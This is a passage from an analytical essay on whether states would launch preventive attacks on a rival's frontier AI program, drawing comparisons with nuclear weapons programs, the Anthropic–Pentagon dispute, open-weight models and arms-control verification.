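Companies also publish far more than weapons programs do. The Manhattan Project hid its budget from nearly all of Congress, whereas Amazon and Microsoft discuss their budgets with investors every quarter. OpenAI has disclosed that the power capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Foreign governments can also pay for access to a commercial model and test it, which nobody could do with a bomb design.

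But the information is incomplete. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic's computing power, and it couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Companies publish what helps them sell products or raise money, and they have commercial reasons to keep their best research methods secret. A foreign government may therefore know roughly what a company is spending and still be surprised by what it builds.

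Private investment may also fall without any action by a rival, because the companies increasingly depend on outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and describes a shift toward leases, private credit and other borrowing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel both contributed.

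A government considering a strike should account for the chance that investors will end the program anyway. If that chance is one in three, the expected benefit of the baseline strike falls from 6 to 4, which no longer outweighs its downsides. The Manhattan Project could not have ended this way because it had no shareholders.

So far, though, investors' doubts have had little visible effect on the plans. The four companies' total guidance was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The October guidance came out before the sell-off, so it can't show how the companies would react to a long slump. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler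 capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Even after a crash, the existing data centres would remain, and their price might fall enough to attract a government buyer.

### Why it might alarm a rival

A government can take over private capability in an emergency. In early 1942 the United States stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car companies spent the rest of the war making tanks, trucks and aircraft. A preventer aware of this precedent will count at least part of a rival's private AI industry as potential military power, much as it would a civilian enrichment plant.

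A takeover could also turn gradual growth into the kind of sudden shift that makes bargaining fail. Suppose commercial models add 1 unit of potential military power each year, but the armed forces don't use them. If the government seizes the models after five years, it gains up to 5 units at once, more than the 3 it could concede in the earlier example. In practice the armed forces would need time to adapt the models, and some of the people who know them best might resign. Still, a rival can't assume that military power will grow as steadily as commercial models improve.

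*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a state program modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A rival that expects Washington to adopt the idea has less reason to be reassured by the private ownership of AI companies today.

Private ownership also makes it harder for governments to make credible promises of restraint. Even a sincere promise from the US government would mean little if a company could ignore it or defeat it in court. One proposal for reassuring China is to leave American AI facilities deliberately vulnerable, so that China could punish any misuse of an American lead. Mueller points out that this would be politically difficult because the facilities belong mainly to several private companies. Those companies would presumably object to leaving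 their facilities exposed.

A government could make its promises of restraint more believable by gaining more control over its AI companies. But the same control would let it seize their models in a crisis, so a rival may be just as frightened. I see no level of control that would solve both problems, though a law that let the government stop training runs without letting it take the models might help a little.

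Companies and individuals who want to attract investment also have strong reasons to exaggerate. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival, but he notes that the US government has fairly little say in the matter. Suppose a rival's true loss L would be 5. A strike that averts 60% of that loss saves the rival only 3, less than the 4 it would lose by striking. If company announcements convince the rival that L is 10, the same strike appears to save 6 and looks worthwhile. Foreign analysts know that companies exaggerate, but they may not know by how much, and being wrong about a real breakthrough could be very harmful.

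The same companies may spend too little on protection, because each bears only part of the harm from an attack on its country's AI industry. Spare facilities and tighter security cost money and slow down research, and Mueller expects a powerful private sector to resist such sacrifices unless it sees the need for them. Poorly protected targets mean a higher s and a lower C for the preventer.

### How independent are the companies?

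The best recent U.S. test is the dispute between Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

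On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

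Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other under a 2018 law on procurement security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

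A foreign government could conclude from this that the state does not closely control its frontier developers, since the company was independent enough to refuse the military's terms and the military responded by giving up its product. But it could also conclude that the ruling gives the department a stronger threat to use against the next company. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk. Companies that depend heavily on defence work may now give in sooner.

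But the dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and it did little to reduce Anthropic's ability to build new ones. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during the confrontation. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of that. If Washington wanted to stop Anthropic from training models because of a foreign threat, withholding its own business would not be enough. It would need a law or an emergency power that applied to the company's other customers or its computing power, and this case is little guide to whether the courts would accept one.

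China's government has more ways to direct its companies. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2025 officials reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's AI chips.

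Even so, Chinese AI is not simply a state program. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, grew out of a hedge fund. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the nine companies that TrendForce expects to invest a total of $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five American companies on the list will invest more than $800 billion, so the four Chinese ones probably account for no more than about $150 billion.

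The two countries would therefore respond to threats differently. An American threat might affect Chinese companies fairly quickly, because Beijing could restrain them at a low r and with a high q. But a Chinese promise to keep commercial models out of military hands would be hard to believe. If China threatened the United States, Washington might want to comply but struggle to do so. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI from an American company. That doubt would lower the L they expect from an American lead.

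Companies also influence the policies of the governments that are supposed to restrain them. The working paper *When the Chips Are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, April 2026) describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites their paper on how the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. It also quotes an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". This amounts to favouring preventive action, in the broad sense that includes export controls. Nvidia has lobbied against export controls because it loses Chinese customers under them. Companies can therefore push a government toward prevention or away from it, depending on who expects to profit.

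### Private companies in nuclear programs

Companies also did much of the work on the first atomic bombs. According to Brookings, DuPont built heavy water plants in West Virginia, Alabama and Indiana. It also built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government chose the goal, paid for the work and owned the result, and a president could have ended the project by cancelling the contracts.

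The network around Abdul Qadeer Khan is a closer parallel to commercial AI. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took uranium centrifuge designs home. Pakistan then bought much of its equipment from European companies. Later, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries. A Malaysian company that made parts for Libya said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

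Governments that wanted to stop this trade also had to reach private companies through other states. The United States spent years pressing European governments to tighten their export controls, with mixed results. In 1981, someone bombed Swiss and West German suppliers of Pakistan's program to stop the trade directly. Nobody proved who was responsible, but Israel has long been suspected.

In October 2003, American and British officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya from A. Q. Khan's network. Libya was already negotiating with Washington and London, and two months later it agreed to give up its weapons programs. Because Khan's customers were governments, outsiders could end a sale by persuading the buyer, which they can't do when an AI company sells to millions of businesses and individuals.

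Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many analysts doubt that Khan could have shipped so much equipment without the army's help, but foreign governments could not easily prove whether Pakistan had been unable or unwilling to control him. If an AI company broke an agreement, its government could also say the company had acted without approval. That claim would be more believable than Pakistan's, because AI companies make most of their own investment decisions.

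## Many developers instead of one national program

A government that stops one of a rival's AI developers may find that another reaches the same capability a few months later, whereas a rival whose only nuclear weapons program is destroyed has to start again. How much this weakens the case for prevention depends on where the other developers are and whose power they increase.

Discussions of AI often conflate three situations. A single state can have many firms near the frontier, so a rival must stop all of them to stop the state. Several states can have frontier developers, so holding back one state leaves the others free to continue. Developers can also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A strike cannot take back a released model, but the rival can download it too.

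### What a follower does to the gain from a strike

The baseline strike gains 6 at a cost of 4 because it delays the target's only program by six years. Suppose the target has a second developer one year behind the first. Stopping the leader then postpones the loss only until the follower catches up a year later, so s falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the gain falls from 6 to 1, which is less than the cost of 4. The strike would be worthwhile only if the follower were more than four years behind.

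The preventer could try to stop every developer at once. If the target has five developers at about the same level, and each attack independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The gain falls to about 3.5, which is less than 4 even before subtracting the losses from four extra attacks. With a 95% chance of success per attack, the gain would be 4.6, leaving little to offset those losses. The chance of stopping all five is somewhat higher if failures tend to happen together, for example because one leak would warn every developer.

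Having more developers also makes a breakthrough more likely. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Anyone trying to prevent a breakthrough therefore has more reason to worry, and the number of developers also makes prevention harder.

Only developers that add to the target's power count as followers. If the United States stopped the leading Chinese developer, the next Chinese developer to reach the same level would restore the threat. If OpenAI reached that level, it would instead reduce L, which measures what the United States loses to China. Google would be a follower if China had stopped OpenAI, but it would help protect the United States if the United States had stopped a Chinese developer.

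### How close the developers are

Many firms develop frontier AI, but they are concentrated in a few countries. The five developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, and all belong to American companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading firms in China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Medium 3, a model from the well-known French developer Mistral, scored about 135 on the capabilities index in May 2025, when OpenAI's best model had scored 147.

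The gaps within each of the two leading countries are small. The table lists scores for some of the strongest models Epoch AI had assessed by late May 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
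| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

At the usual rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI led Google by about ten weeks and Moonshot led Alibaba by about five. A strike that caused a ten-week delay would avert only 2% of the loss over a decade, for a gain of 0.2. Each score also has an uncertainty range of roughly ten points, so a preventer couldn't be sure which developer was leading.

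The order has changed since then. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a different index, behind Anthropic's best model at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's and Google's at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 a US government centre tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

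The most recent measurement is from 3 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a proprietary model had first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the model did not change.

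Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka points out that companies may also have better models they haven't released.

Models that are close in general ability can be further apart in a skill with military uses. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of the earlier Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Moonshot has since replaced that model with a stronger one, so the figures are a poor guide to the gap today.

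### When the follower learns from the leader

The follower calculation assumes that the second developer would arrive on schedule even if the first disappeared. It may arrive later if it has been learning from the first. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched OpenAI's first reasoning models 130 days after their release, using a similar approach. A developer that knows an approach works can avoid spending time on approaches that fail.

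Some developers may copy more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it. 佘 (2026) replies in a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after the American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot credits the earlier K3's gains to its own changes in model design. One release is fairly weak evidence against the view that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, since Moonshot could have collected training data before the defences tightened.

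Suppose a follower is one year behind but would need three years to reach the leader's level without the leader's work to learn from. Stopping the leader then raises s from 0.1 to 0.3. The gain of 3 is still less than the cost of 4, but sabotage with a cost below 3 might be worthwhile.

If Chinese developers learn mainly from American ones, an attack on the American leader would also slow China's own companies. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose a "fast follower" strategy for this reason. China would let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or reproduce the results and try to put the technology to better use. Under that strategy, espionage would be a priority and preventive action could be counterproductive.

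The strategy is attractive if being second does little harm. A preventer that expects to catch up within a year, with no lasting harm from the delay, faces a loss of about 1 instead of 10. Prevention that itself caused a loss of 4 wouldn't be worthwhile, even if it were certain to succeed. But the strategy stops working if the leader gains a lasting first-mover advantage or becomes much better at keeping secrets. Tighter security at American companies would protect their lead, but it might also give Beijing more reason to attack it.

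### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight release is close to irreversible, because people around the world can keep copies. For the capability in that model, s is nearly zero. The shift in power between rival governments may also be small, since both can use the same model. Some shift would remain, because a state with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

States and groups without a frontier developer may see the bigger change. Models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates,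 for roughly $1,000 each. Stopping one government's AI program would do little to reduce this kind of threat.

A preventer that fears a model will be released has to act before the release, a deadline that gradual progress doesn't impose. Nuclear knowledge has also leaked and spread. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the general methods behind the bomb. But readers of the report still needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build one, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only computers to run it.

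### How many states sought the bomb

Nuclear weapons spread to more countries than frontier AI has so far, but much more slowly. By common counts, around 30 states have at least explored building them and fewer than 20 have made a serious attempt. Ten succeeded, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

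A preventer that stopped one of these programs usually didn't face a second developer in the same country. But a national program could include several routes to a weapon. The Manhattan Project used three methods of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium, so sabotaging one plant might not have stopped it. Iran later divided its enrichment between Natanz and Fordow. The five-target calculation also applies to these programs, although one government controlled all the routes and could have agreed to give them up together.

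### Shared inputs as targets

Many AI developers depend on the same few suppliers, so anyone trying to stop them may not need to stop each one separately. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced ones. Ownership of computing power is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the share held by five American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

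If all five developers in the earlier example relied on one facility, a single attack with a 90% chance of success would gain 5.4, compared with 3.5 for five separate attacks. Prevention at a cost of 4 would then be worthwhile again.

However, destroying a chip factory doesn't destroy the chips already in data centres. If the developers could continue at half speed with those chips, the gain would fall to 2.7. Large data centres are a more immediate target, but each of the five companies owns many, and a developer can store copies of its models elsewhere. The preventer may also need the same supplier. An attack on TSMC would hurt American developers badly, so it would be an odd choice for the US government. Chinese developers would lose less because they have had less access to TSMC's best chips.

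Mueller lists chip factories, data centres and power supplies among possible targets. He thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively, but he advises against creating single points of failure. Protecting only part of the sector might achieve little, because an attacker can look for the weakest part.

Controls on supply bottlenecks can also be evaded. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the chips may have passed through Malaysia, since China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion.

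The United States has misjudged a bottleneck before. In the 1940s, some American analysts believed that their country had cornered the market in the raw materials for an atomic bomb. This belief contributed to estimates that the Soviet Union would probably not test one until 1953, four years later than it did.

### When both sides expect to get the technology

So far, the preventer has tried to stop a rival without considering whether it might soon have the same technology itself. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models two states that may each acquire a new military technology in any period. In the model, war is more likely when one state has a much better chance than the other of acquiring it.

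Let p₀₀ be the preventer's current chance of winning a war. It becomes p₁₀ if only the preventer gets the technology, p₀₁ if only the target does, and p₁₁ if both do. If the preventer's chance of acquiring it next period is a and the target's is b, the expected change in the preventer's position is

a(1 − b)(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (1 − a)b(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + ab(p₁₁ − p₀₀).

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched now and would be again if both had the technology, but either would have a 90% chance of winning if it alone had the technology. The table shows what happens if each side's loss from war is a tenth of the stake in every period and the discount factor is 0.9.

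| Preventer's chance next period | Target's chance next period | Expected loss in chance of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | None | Peace |
| 5% | 30% | 10 points | War if the preventer expects a later attack |
| 80% | 90% | 4 points | Peace |

The target is more likely to get the technology in the third row than in the second, but the danger is lower because the preventer will probably get it too. This assumes that the old balance of power returns once both states have the technology. If one state has much stronger conventional forces and the technology makes them less useful, that state can lose relative power even if both get the technology at the same time.

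The middle row shows why fear of a later war can cause one now. If the preventer would have only a 5% chance per period of catching up after the target got the technology, the target wouldn't bother to attack, and peace holds. If that chance were 30%, the target would attack to protect its monopoly, so the preventer, foreseeing this, attacks first.

Bas and Coe therefore find that once one side has the technology, the risk of an attack can be higher if its rival is likely to catch up. With the numbers above, a state with a monopoly attacks if its rival's chance of catching up exceeds about 11% per period. Their historical example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand, where Māori tribes that had bought guns from European traders attacked tribes that hadn't, knowing that their advantage would be brief. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might also attack to preserve its lead. In Bas and Coe's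 model, the prospect of a rival catching up quickly is a reason to attack because war settles the contest permanently. It would be a reason not to attack if doing so delayed the rival by only a few months.

Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as an example of the case in which neither side has the technology. Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt, which gave Egypt a reason to attack first. On one account, Israel thought Egyptian troop movements were preparation for a strike on its reactor at Dimona, so it attacked first. Historians dispute how much the nuclear program mattered, so the war is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

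Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assume that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They add that nobody will be sure how large a temporary lead is or how long it will last, which reduces the temptation to take drastic action. If they are right, the United States and China are close to the first or third row of the table.

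The measured gaps of three to eight months support their premise reasonably well, but how large a difference in capabilities those gaps represent depends on the speed of progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a three-month lead means tasks about 1.7 times as long. If an intelligence explosion shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. The difference in capabilities between two countries could therefore become much larger even if the gap in months stayed the same.

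### Several possible preventers

More than one state may want to stop the same target. They all benefit if somebody else acts, but the state that strikes bears most of the burden and faces the retaliation. Suppose three states would each gain 3 from a strike that imposes a loss of 4 on whoever carries it out. Together they would gain 9, but none of them would strike alone. They would have to share the burden, and each would have a reason to contribute as little as possible.

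Free riding can prevent action even when a state that knew it was alone would always strike. Suppose a strike by either of two states would bring each a gain of 6, but a state that strikes would bear a loss of 4. Each would rather wait for the other to strike. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each strikes with probability one third, so there is a 44% chance that neither does. With three such states, the chance that nobody strikes rises to 54%.

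China's nuclear program gave both superpowers this kind of opportunity. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Soviet leaders about stopping the program, but they showed no interest. In 1969, after China had tested its first weapons, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country went ahead. They had other reasons for restraint, including the risk of a wider war, but each would have gained something if the other had acted.

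Free riding matters less for frontier AI while the United States and China are each other's main rival, because neither can expect a third state to stop the other. Smaller states that fear both may still rely on the two to stop each other.

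## Civilian value and the price of stopping

A government that cancels a nuclear weapons program gives up little besides a military capability. If it stops frontier AI development, it also gives up the income from using the same models in offices, laboratories and hospitals. This civilian value makes the government harder to deter from developing AI. It also makes stopping that development more expensive for a rival that supplies the industry or uses its products. But the rival may also have more to fear, because a richer state can afford a stronger military.

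### Why customers make a target harder to deter

The target invests unless it thinks the probability of a strike is above (v + g − k)/(v + g + h). For the baseline weapons program, the civilian return v was zero and the threshold was 36%. If v is 20, twice the gain in power g, and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 28/42, or 67%. If v is 50, the threshold is 81%.

This weakens Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result that certain detection can deter an investment without a war. A real government that detects a program may still decide not to strike. If the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the preventer would strike, that risk deters the weapons program but not the program with customers. Better satellites wouldn't change this, because the target doubts the preventer's resolve.

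A threat that the target considers certain could still work, because the target would collect neither v nor g and would lose k and h, which total 14, however large v might have been. This assumes that the strike comes before the civilian returns. But frontier developers sell each model while they train the next, so the target might earn 15 before the strike. It would then come out 1 ahead and would invest even if it knew the strike was coming. A preventer that waits until the models look dangerous gives the target time to earn that money.

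The target of deterrence acts on the returns it expects, so investors who overestimate AI's profits are as hard to deter as those who predict them correctly, at least until they discover the mistake.

### Giving up the bomb and keeping the reactor

So far the target has had to choose between the whole program and nothing. A preventer might be satisfied if the target gave up only the military part, and in that case civilian value makes deterrence easier. Suppose the preventer leaves purely civilian programs alone. The target can then collect 20 safely, or risk losing it to gain another 10 in power. If both programs cost the same, the target does better with the civilian one whenever the chance of a strike on the full program exceeds

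g / (v + g + h).

When v is 20, this is 10/42, or 24%. A threat too weak to stop the original weapons program can now deter the target from military work, because the target has something valuable to lose.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain of this kind. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. The treaty doesn't say whether this right includes enriching uranium, and the United States has long rejected Iran's claim that it does.

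The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. A plant that can supply one large power reactor could instead make enough material for roughly 20 bombs a year. Power reactors without an enrichment plant worry other governments much less. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes back the spent fuel. Israel and the United States did not strike Bushehr when they bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, though the risk of spreading radioactive material was also a good reason to avoid it.

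Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that a sharp line between peaceful and military uses makes nuclear nonproliferation much easier than controlling AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep those countries' nuclear programs peaceful. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line because a model that helps chemists make drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

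The best reply is that the line between civilian and military nuclear work is much less sharp than this. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, although Klyman and Piliero describe plutonium extraction as having no peaceful purpose. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), quote a 1963 US intelligence estimate that described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968, the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programs would be the closest to a bomb.

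Still, Klyman and Piliero are right that the line works fairly well in practice. This is largely because suppliers sell fuel but keep the means of producing it. AI companies do something similar when they let customers use a model over the internet but keep its weights. The customer gets much of the civilian value, and the company can watch for misuse and cut off access. This could satisfy countries that have no frontier developer, but it does little to ease the rivalry between the United States and China, since both already train their own models.

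### Why AI may fall into a dead zone for arms control

A target can keep the civilian part of its program only if others can check that it has given up the rest. Vaynman and Volpe argue that their ability to check depends on two features of the technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, develop along different paths and appear in different places, and on how long converting one into the other takes. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

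If outsiders can't tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need to inspect more closely. If the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. When both are true, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals too much for states to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
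| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: governments considered limits but did not agree on them |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some of these changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes. They rated distinguishability and integration in each episode, then examined treaties, failed negotiations and internal government documents to see what had hindered agreement. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

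Space technology shows how an agreement can become harder to reach when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart. Early military and civilian satellites looked and behaved differently, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they had no good way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

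The evidence is weaker for some cells of the table than for others, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of these is motor vehicles, where the lack of a treaty limiting trucks may mean only that nobody wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe also did their own rating of both the technologies and the outcomes. The archival record on anti-satellite weapons is more persuasive than the count of 23 because it shows officials rejecting a ban for the reasons the theory predicts.

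AI isn't among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they place AI in the dead zone by extrapolation. The extrapolation seems reasonable. A military model can run on the same chips as a commercial one, so inspectors might need to examine its code and training data to tell the two apart. That inspection would reveal a great deal about both the armed forces and the companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that converting a civilian AI system to military use could take hours instead of months.

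An agreement could avoid some of these problems by limiting the number of chips, which inspectors can count without reading code. But a limit on chips restricts hospitals and banks as well as the army. With AI in the dead zone, a preventer can't reliably offer to leave civilian uses alone, so it faces the 67% threshold instead of the 24% one.

Governments might be able to move AI out of the dead zone. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly for that reason. The superpowers then moved their missiles into underground silos, where they would be harder to destroy, while space rockets stayed above ground. The two became easy to tell apart, and agreements followed in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could run their AI on separate networks and hardware, or add verifiable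 markers to it. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", could enforce these standards.

These measures would help outsiders recognise the military systems that a state admits to having. They would do much less to reassure a rival that expects the state to convert its civilian models in a crisis. A missile silo takes years to build, so satellites can detect a growing missile force, but a company could copy a model onto a military network in an afternoon.

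### Acting against a civilian program

A foreign government that looks at a large data centre can estimate its computing power but can't tell whether the chips are being used to design drugs or plan air raids, and the same building may be used for both in one day. Guards, air defences and a private power supply reveal little about its purpose either, since any owner would want to protect such an expensive asset and keep it running.

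A preventer that acts on such weak evidence may destroy a civilian program, and the mistake could do the preventer serious harm. In the baseline case, the preventer had to be at least 67% sure of the threat before striking. If striking a civilian program carries an extra penalty of 3, because allies withdraw their support and neutral countries side with the victim, the preventer must be at least 78% sure. In the earlier example, discovering a data centre raised a rival's suspicion only from 20% to 22%, so the discovery alone is far from enough to justify an attack.

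Governments have struck dual-use sites on disputed evidence before. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which had made a large share of the country's medicines. The Clinton administration said that a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden. Many analysts later doubted both claims. The United States suffered little for the strike because Sudan could not retaliate. China or the United States would be able to retaliate if another country attacked a site on its territory.

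A government considering a preventive attack doesn't need to find out what a rival's civilian models are doing today if it expects the rival's armed forces to take them over in a war. Soviet officials feared that the Space Shuttle, a civilian spacecraft, could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, according to Vaynman and Volpe. A government that reasons like this doesn't recognise any program as civilian, so it will never believe it has struck a civilian program by mistake. Whether it attacks then depends on what it would lose by attacking.

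### When the preventer shares the benefits

Suppose the preventer sells chips to the target's AI industry, uses its models and owns shares in its companies. If it stopped the program, it would lose business worth 3. The cost of prevention, C, then rises from 4 to 7 while the gain is still 6, so prevention is no longer worthwhile.
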